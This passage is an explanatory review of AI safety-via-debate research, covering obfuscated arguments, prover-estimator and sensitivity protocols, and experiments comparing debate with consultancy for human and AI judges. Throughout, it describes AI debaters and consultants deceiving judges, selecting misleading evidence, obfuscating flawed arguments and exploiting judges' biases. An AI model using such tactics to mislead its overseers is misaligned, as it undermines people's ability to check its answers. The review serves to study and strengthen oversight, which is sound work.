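Their simplest illustration is the question of whether the enormous number RSA-2048 has any prime factors. Mathematicians have tests that show a number has factors without finding them, so the honest debater can present such a test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are, and finding them is extremely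 difficult. The dishonest debater can also object that the proof of the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about their physics questions, on subjects such as icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and they saw no feature that separated these arguments from honest ones.

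In this method, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge assumes it is true. The debater argues for it, then does the same with further claims. A wrong answer eventually rests on false claims, but the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

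Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much in telling an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because nearly all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the error is 2%.

This is the most serious objection to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, because the honest debater can know that the opponent is wrong without being able to show where. It matters less for the experiments with stories, because even if a debater defending a false answer confuses the judge, an opponent with the whole text can usually find the passage that was misused. The same debate about 10,000 documents might be more like the physics questions.

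### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns points when the estimator's probabilities are wrong or inconsistent in the direction the prover named, and earns more for larger errors.

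Suppose the prover uses five subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each an 80% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 20 points. If the prover again hides a flaw among five subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 4 points. A prover who can't locate the flaw therefore gains little from it, and the estimator wins without locating it either.

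Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result for each side. An honest prover who can answer all the subclaims can beat any estimator, as long as the argument is stable. An honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power, even if the argument isn't stable. But the computing power is comparable only if the prover uses just a few subclaims per step, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra one.

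Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most:

ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, a quarter of the favourable studies (one sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can therefore make the conclusion certain to change, so ρ is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

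An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The researchers corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

The stability assumption limits how much this reply helps the true side. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the estimator can defeat that answer by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, and they would rather reject both than let obfuscated falsehoods win.

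*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose a debater lists two thirds of the papers in a field as supporting some assumption. If most papers in the field don't support it, at least a quarter of the list must be wrong, so an opponent who checks one listed paper at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the debater lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to small errors.

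Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy has to fit the particular prover. But the new protocol can still require many runs. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the chance of reaching a false claim in one run could be as low as (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so a 95% chance of finding one would take about 190 runs. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

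An argument in which every step has to be right can still be stable if it has few steps, because its ρ is the number of steps. The argument that Pashkov framed the Cubans needed about three steps, which makes it slightly more stable than the drug example. An argument with 300 such steps would be much less stable.

### The opponent can show it briefly

Once the opponent knows where a flaw is, they can demonstrate it in a few steps. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers up to a large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 splits leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

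*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general limit on how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide it correctly. If a circuit with s logic gates can solve a yes-or-no problem, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. This limit covers only the judge's work. In the example with primes, the opponent still needs to know which half contains the false count.

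Debates can be this short only if refuting one point is enough to win. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where a team loses marks for leaving any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. Deciding a debate on one point makes less sense when a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, because the case can still hold without one of them. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They say this needs testing, since people often find it hard to judge arguments that combine weak evidence.

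The opponent can also struggle when none of the dishonest debater's statements is false. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano describe, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, but the rules required the opponent to dispute one of them. The researchers solved this by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Debaters in the story experiments could always do this, since nobody restricted their objections.

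A harder objection is that falsehoods may take less effort to produce than to refute. Kovařík and Carey show how this can happen even when nobody lies. One fact may look like a serious problem for the true answer until another fact resolves it. The false side needs one turn to raise the problem, and the true side needs at least one to resolve it, or several if the explanation is complicated. The false side can keep raising problems like this to stall until the judge runs out of patience.

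In debates about stories, a misleading argument often takes about as much effort to answer as to make. If a debater quotes a line out of context, the opponent can often answer by quoting the next line. A vague suggestion about a character's motives is harder to answer, because it may take one sentence to make and three passages to dispel.

### The judge recognises it and counts it

The formal models mostly assume this premise. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each new fact, though it ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. Human judges reason much less well than this. Irving and colleagues worry, for example, that a judge might keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point even after the opponent has shown that the debater's other, weaker point is misleading.

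A judge also can't be relied on to notice the truth without help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI advisers argue for true or false answers to questions about science, logic and probability. They found only limited evidence that advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, and only among people who were already confident in their own answer. The advisers had no opponent, so the result is a reason to add one and doesn't show that judges ignore a good rebuttal.

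A judge can also learn from what a debater fails to say. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, show this with a small model. Five independent facts each favour one of two answers, and the correct answer is the one that most of them favour. The debaters know all five. They can't lie, and they can present only facts that favour their own side. The judge has time to hear two facts. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the researchers worked out the best rule for the judge under three procedures:

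| Procedure | Combinations the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|
| One debater presents a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 of 32 |
| One debater presents two facts and the other says nothing | 4 of 32 |
| Both debaters present one fact at the same time | 5 of 32 |

When each debater presents one fact, the score is 1 to 1, but the judge can still do so well because the best rule accepts only certain replies to each opening fact. A debater who can't give an accepted reply loses, since this suggests that the missing fact favours the other side.

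People seem to have a rough sense of this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute about which of two television channels was better. An expert had compared the channels on each weekday, and the opponent had just cited Tuesday's report. The students could reply with Wednesday's report or Thursday's, which favoured their side equally. Most of them (69%) thought Wednesday's was the better reply, perhaps because choosing a more distant day suggests that the nearer one was unfavourable.

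In this model, hearing a reply is only slightly better than hearing one speaker, but that speaker faces a strict test in which only certain pairs of facts are enough to win. The judges in consultancy have no such test. The model also gives every fact the same weight, so it is closer to an interpretive question with many small considerations than to a clear-cut one. It does give judges of both kinds a reason to notice when a debater answers a direct challenge with something else.

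### The debate lasts long enough

Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins in their model if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone and the opponent can't stop them. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the debate's outcome can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the true answer is that ten conditions all hold. The true side has to reveal all ten facts, and with fewer than ten turns it can't do that unless the false side helps. The result is encouraging for clear-cut questions that one or two passages settle, because even a short debate has room for them.

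Real judges don't always recognise a deciding passage, so the false side's evidence still matters. In the invented example, the true side had two quotes worth 3 to 1 each. If the false side has four misleading quotes instead of two, and the true side answers none of them, the odds are:

(3 × 3) ÷ (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 9 ÷ 16

The judge is now only 36% confident in the truth. If the true side has time to answer two of the four, the judge's confidence goes back up to 69%.

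Extra turns don't automatically help the true side. Suppose each side can quote six passages and the false side has six misleading ones. The true side can use two quotes as evidence and four as answers, which again leaves two misleading quotes unanswered and the judge at 69%. Extra turns help only when the false side runs out of misleading quotes. If it has just four, the true side can answer them all and the judge reaches 90%. A short story probably doesn't contain many good misleading quotes if the question is clear-cut, but a long report might.

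Kovařík and Carey also suggest a way to check whether a debate is working without knowing the right answer, which is to reverse the order in which the debaters speak. If this makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. The digit experiment fits this. With four pixels and no requirement for the false side to commit to a digit, the true side won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the false side had to commit, these rates rose to 83.8% and 86.7%, and the order hardly mattered.

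## How large the advantage is

None of these premises determines how often the true side should win, so researchers have to measure the size of its advantage in experiments. They have rated the two sides' arguments, counted the true side's wins, and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who did not. These three measures can give very different results.

### Ratings, wins and gains

Ratings of argument quality measure how well each debater argued their side, so the close scores in the two-turn study from 2022 don't mean that the two sides were equally convincing. Ratings and verdicts can even favor opposite sides. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models won more often when they defended what they believed, but another model rated their arguments higher when they argued against their beliefs.

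The true side's win rate equals judge accuracy, which is how often judges choose the right answer. It includes cases they would have got right without the debate.

The gain from debate is judge accuracy with a debate minus accuracy without one, so it depends on what the judges without a debate are given. Suppose judges who see a debate are right 80% of the time. If judges who have only the question are right 50% of the time, the gain is 30 points. If judges who can skim the story are right 77% of the time, the gain over them is 3 points, even though the true side still wins 80% of the debates.

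### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns arguing and judging: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. In some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, argued in place of a person, but all the judges were people.

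| Who argued | Procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The true side won a high share of the human debates with judges who had mostly started out undecided. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

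Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, because the false side succeeded less often in debate. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, whereas the false side won 16% of debates. If half the consultants had the correct answer, the overall consultancy accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of those consultants. The true side did about as well against an opponent, winning 84% of debates.

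Lying consultants did worse than 50%, and they could not have reached 50% by refusing to answer and leaving the judge to guess. A consultant with the correct answer has every reason to cooperate, so a refusal would reveal that the consultant was lying.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch the model in a clumsy lie, or get it to make a good case for the other answer, and treat either as a strong sign that it was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant gives no such sign, so some doubt always remains. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent in debates. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

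The scores in the table also take the judges' confidence into account. A judge's score was:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who said 50% and stopped immediately would score log₂(0.5) = −1. Judges did better than that on average only in human debates. In the other settings they did worse, even though they were right at least 74% of the time. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A judge who gave the correct answer a 1% chance scored −6.6 before the penalty for extra rounds.

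### How firm the ten-point difference is

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 25, so the evidence is weak for a headline result. The published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. One more wrong verdict among the debates would raise the p-value to 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

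This was also the only significant difference in accuracy among the six possible pairs of the four settings. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, to correct for six comparisons, would lower it to 0.008. That is probably too strict, because the study's main purpose was to measure the effect of a skilled human opponent.

The sessions weren't fully independent either. The same judges appear many times, some debates share a story or even a question, and the consultancies began months after the debates with a somewhat different group of people. Michael and colleagues found little sign that the choice of story or question determined the outcome. They also fitted a logistic regression to account for differences in judges' skill. Its coefficient for human consultancy relative to human debate is −0.7, which means the odds of a correct verdict are about half as high in consultancy as in debate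 (e⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.5). The p-value is 0.0487, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the regression doesn't adjust for who was arguing.

The evidence for a difference in length is much stronger. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0 (p < 0.0001), so judges were not more accurate in debates because they read for longer.

### Debates between AI models

Khan and colleagues began their main human experiment in December 2023. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, again using the most persuasive of 16 versions of each speech. Twenty-one people judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions, giving 953 verdicts. An AI judge worked on the same questions.

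| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge gained 28 points over having no debate. The AI judge was close to chance without one, so it apparently couldn't answer from memory of the stories. When it could read the whole story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed this much of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text:

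(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 62%

The human figure of 60% comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, so the 28-point difference for people may partly reflect a difference in how hard the questions were. This is unlikely to matter much, because human accuracy in debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% in every batch of questions that Khan and colleagues tried.

For human judges, debate again beat consultancy by ten points. The difference was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Because a different team found the same difference with other debaters and judges, the result from human debaters is more believable. But many of the 953 verdicts concern the same question, so the evidence is less varied than 953 verdicts on different questions would be.

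Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy even in a pilot with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and no selection among speeches, whereas Michael and colleagues found no difference with GPT-4. Michael's team says it may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's instructions, which seems a likely explanation.

### What went wrong when judges chose the false answer

Both teams examined the cases in which a human judge was wrong and recorded the causes. A case could have more than one cause. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts that involved each of the main ones:

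| Cause | Debates, Michael | Consultancies, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked or misread a key point | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| True side didn't answer its opponent properly | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
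| Judge couldn't get key evidence from the consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

In debates, the most common problem was that the true side did not use the best quotation from the story. In consultancies, the consultant usually had the deciding evidence and withheld it. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters should make debate more accurate and more skilled consultants should make consultancy less accurate.

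Correcting the true side's poor use of evidence could make a large difference. It contributed to about 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. If all 11 had gone the other way, judge accuracy would have been:

(154 − 13) ÷ 154 = 92%

This would be about the highest possible, given the faulty questions in the dataset. The estimate is optimistic because some of those cases also had other causes, and because someone who rereads a lost debate with the answer key can nearly always find a better quotation. A more skilled false side would also find better quotations. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their false-side debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily.

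### The same model on both sides

The true side could win a debate because the better debater was defending it. To separate the debater's skill from the answer's advantage, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which each model defended both the true and the false answer. They entered 20 debaters, made from four language models with different methods of choosing or revising speeches. Each played four matches on a set of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

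They turned the results into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 200-point lead makes the exponent −0.5, so the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.316) = 76%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so the researchers could set one model's rating to zero and measure the others relative to it.

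Khan and colleagues gave every debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, and the ratings were higher for correct answers. When a model debates a copy of itself, the gap between its two ratings predicts how often the true side wins, because nothing else distinguishes the debaters. By the same formula, the AI judge's accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to about 350.

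These numbers depend on the judge as well as the debaters. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker judges, the ratings moved closer together and accuracy fell, because those judges were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Some of the true side's advantage may also come from companies training their models to be honest. These models often conceded when they had to defend the incorrect answer, and a concession counts as a true-side win even if the false answer was defensible. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by changing the instructions and using the most tempting wrong answer. Honesty training can't explain the results from human debaters, who had no such training and competed for a place on a leaderboard for the false side.

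### What happens as debaters become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues found that the debaters with the highest overall ratings also had the largest gaps in favour of the true side. When these debaters argued against copies of themselves on a separate set of 400 questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive ones. These results matter because debate is meant for powerful systems, and it would fail with them if better debaters misled judges more often.

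In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. When the researchers chose from more versions of each speech, consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so choosing among speeches mainly helped them find better ways to deceive. In debate, a model that finds a better way to deceive faces an opponent that has also improved.

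In a smaller experiment, human judges were also less accurate with two less persuasive debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with the GPT-4 models. They were about equally accurate with these two debaters, although AI judges had rated the two 139 points apart. People and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive, so a trend in ratings from an AI judge may not apply to people.

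The size of the advantage also depends on which model selects the speeches. In the main tournament, the same model picked and judged the speeches. When GPT-4-Base picked them instead, judge accuracy fell and its link with persuasiveness weakened.

Later researchers found the same trend, but it was weaker. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters on text-only tasks, including QuALITY, and every debater had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer. This advantage appeared to grow slightly with overall skill on tasks with a hidden text, but showed no clear trend on the others. Choosing the best of four speeches made Gemini 1.5 Pro better at winning, as measured by its rating, but did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

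Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' instructions instead. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception, and had debaters using them compete on QuALITY questions. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the weaker half of the instructions in almost every style and had a model write variations on the rest. For a small, 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between persuasiveness and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.892.

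That figure probably overstates the trend. Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept one style inept by removing its best performers, and including a group of very bad debaters makes a correlation look stronger. They also used only ten questions for this comparison. In a run with 100 questions, deceptive instructions overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so the trend might not have continued.

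### Why the 2022 experiments found no gain

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help judges, even with a round of rebuttals. Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer debates, questions from the judge, and a text the judge could not read. Later experiments allow a rough test of each explanation.

Questions from the judge seem to matter least. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without them, and that AI judges did slightly worse when another model questioned the debaters. Questions may still help when the debaters are human, since they can notice what is confusing the judge and respond to it.

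Extra rounds didn't help AI judges either. In debates of one to six rounds, Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate after one or two, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. With newer models, Elasky and colleagues found that judges did as well without rebuttals as with them.

Longer debates between people could still help. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may lie less when they expect a reply, but there is little reason to think the same is true of a model that hasn't been trained on debate outcomes. In the human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening.

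Hiding the text is the best supported of the three explanations. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge model they tested did better when it could read the source than when it saw a debate. The judges in 2022 could skim the story, so the debaters had less to add.

The studies also measured the gain against different baselines. In 2022, the judges who saw no arguments still saw the snippets that the writers had chosen, while the comparison judges in Khan and colleagues' study saw only the question and the two answers. Even the single-turn study found a gain of nearly 4 points in its largest group of questions when the comparison was with judges who had only the story.

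Judges did best when they saw quotations without arguments, both in 2022 and in Khan and colleagues' ablation. Much of the later gain therefore seems to come from evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

Quotations alone don't explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Human consultants gave judges more new quotation per round than pairs of debaters did, but judges were still wrong more often with consultants. In a debate, the opponent also shows judges the passages that the other side would have left out.

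### Later experiments with newer models

The models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are now several generations old. Researchers have since measured judges before and after debates between newer models, mostly on questions about the real world:

| Study | Debaters | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, 2025 | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
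| Carro, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with strong opinions about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims were true. The debaters could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Each procedure had 448 sessions, and the final difference of 10 points was significant (p < 0.01).

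In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up with the wrong answer in 63% of the 230 sessions in which the consultant, GPT-4o, defended it. The figure was 13% in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, where GPT-4 was the dishonest consultant. GPT-4o may have been better at deception, but many judges in the later study already believed the wrong answer before the session. Among those who started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing against it, about half changed their minds.

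Carro and colleagues used debates about little-known science and technology. Judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, by 16 percentage points to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but they had started well below chance, so some of the rise may be a drift back towards 50%. The final accuracy corresponds to a gap of only about 50 Elo points between the sides. This small gap doesn't show that the true side's advantage has shrunk as models improved, because the debaters had no hidden passage to reveal to the judges, and many of the judges had started with a false belief about the topic.

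Results with AI judges were less consistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a fairer kind of consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own solution to a problem. They scored judges on how well they recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting the two equally. On logic puzzles, adding a critic raised this score by 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6's. On programming problems, it raised the score for one of three pairs of open models and made no difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as they did without the critic.

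## When judges miss the difference

Exposing a false answer helps the true side only if the judge notices the exposure and gives it enough weight. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by having 369 people judge AI debates about four short detective stories they had not read. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzles had most often thought guilty. Each debater set out facts, made an accusation and then answered the opponent. The instructions barred both from inventing facts, so the false side had to rely on which facts it selected and emphasized.

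### Style without new evidence

For each story, the researchers had a language model write one plain debate and then rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles. A debater might keep returning to its opening facts as a frame for everything else, write at greater length, use legal and forensic jargon, or lean on a fallacy such as a false dilemma. They made two versions of each style for each side:

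4 stories × (1 plain + 4 styles × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

Together, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (p = 0.002). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but with about 75 judges per style, none was significant by itself. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate persuasion, because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason.

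In the researchers' statistical model, a style multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. Suppose that also held in debates the true side would otherwise win 80% of the time. If the false side used one of these styles, the odds for the true side would be:

(80 ÷ 20) ÷ 1.44 = 2.8

The true side would then win about 74% of the time. The typical effect is probably smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the rewrite persuaded at least one of six AI judges and put off none of them. They also never restyled both sides at once, and the effects may cancel if both debaters write at length.

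However, style doesn't explain most of the judges' errors. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall and 51% of the time in the plain debates, so the true side had almost no advantage even there. The choice of stories probably explains much of this. The researchers wanted evidence that allowed competing interpretations, so the questions are more like interpretive ones than clear-cut ones, even though each puzzle has a definite solution. The judges also couldn't ask for a quotation.

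Noticing the style didn't make judges more accurate. After judging, 30% of the judges of rewritten debates correctly named the side with the style. They had sided with it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%), but they were about as accurate (52% against 51%). The style was on the true side in half the debates, so a judge who discounted it could give up a correct verdict as easily as avoid a wrong one. Judges were also poor at telling whether a debate contained the style at all, with 55% reporting bias in the rewritten debates and 49% in the plain ones.

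### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. The true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the gap could reflect differences between the stories as well as a preference for the first speaker.

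Human judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time on the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% of the time on the other two. The six AI judges showed the opposite pattern on the plain debates, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. These verdicts are too few to show much, but they are a reason to doubt that speaking order alone produced the human result. A better test would swap the speaking order within each story.

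In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between AI debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and debates in which they took turns. Their AI judges often favoured whichever answer was in a particular position, and more so in debates than when they answered alone. Randomising the positions keeps this bias from favouring the true or the false side on average, but the bias can still decide individual cases.

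Liu and colleagues also read the explanations that 242 judges gave. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. This is a correlation, and it comes mostly from one story, about a stolen necklace. The deciding clue in that story was heel marks in the carpet, while the false side pointed to a colonel's baggy suit with large pockets. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories only three judges cited it at all.

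The necklace story shows how a judge can miss better evidence. Both the marks and the pockets are in the story, so checking quotations wouldn't help. The judge has to see that large pockets show only that someone could have hidden a necklace.

### Judges who already hold a belief

Many judges in the story experiments started out undecided, but people who supervise AI systems on real questions often already have an opinion. Rahman and colleagues chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, and had them judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Both groups began with about 60% to 64% of the claims right, so a mainstream view didn't guarantee the right answer.

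| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It beat consultancy by a large and significant margin only for mainstream judges, because consultancy made them worse. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates, so the opponent helped them mainly by keeping them from giving up correct answers.

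Judges were also less overconfident after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard from only one adviser. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

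The researchers then had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in each session. Both sides mainly cited conflicting evidence. In consultancy, the models found this strategy in 52% to 56% of cases where the consultant was right and 43% to 48% where the consultant was wrong. Appeals to critical thinking were a little more common when the consultant was wrong (20% to 23%) than when the consultant was right (15%), and rapport-building and storytelling were rare on both sides. Debaters cited conflicting evidence more often than consultants, in about 67% of cases.

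A judge could hardly tell which side is false from differences this small. But the labels record an argument's type, not whether it is sound. A debater who misrepresents a study is still citing conflicting evidence, so the similarity between the two sides doesn't contradict what Parrish and colleagues noticed about false-side writers in 2022.

Carro and colleagues studied weaker beliefs, about technologies most people know little about, using 507 human judgments across five procedures. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose after debate but not after consultancy. The rise is consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. When the researchers asked a different group about a related fact that the debate had not covered, 58.4% were right, not significantly above chance. It therefore isn't clear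 whether judges changed their view of the subject or only of the claim they judged.

In this study, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective experiment, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence seems to be a useful guide when the better argument is also the more convincing one, but a supervisor can't count on that.

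Judges may also have a belief about the system they are judging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and let them question it about difficult problems. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not help overall, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Apparently, people who knew which answer the model preferred deferred to it too readily, and reading the argument for the other answer partly corrected this.

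### When the debaters hold no private text

A debater who can read a story the judge can't see can always tell the judge something new. On a maths problem that everyone can see, a debater can only point out what the judge has overlooked, and the judge may not be able to tell whether the point is right.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. With a hidden text, every AI judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better after a debate than when it answered alone. With nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

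| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

These models are old, but the pattern makes sense. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing it didn't already know. The true side still had an advantage when nothing was hidden from the judge. But it can win these tasks because the judge already knows the answer, so its wins are weak evidence that debate helps.

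In the open versions of both procedures, where the model defends its own choice of answer, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers in debate than in consultancy, and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. For every point of accuracy that an opponent costs on right answers, it must therefore gain this many on wrong ones to break even:

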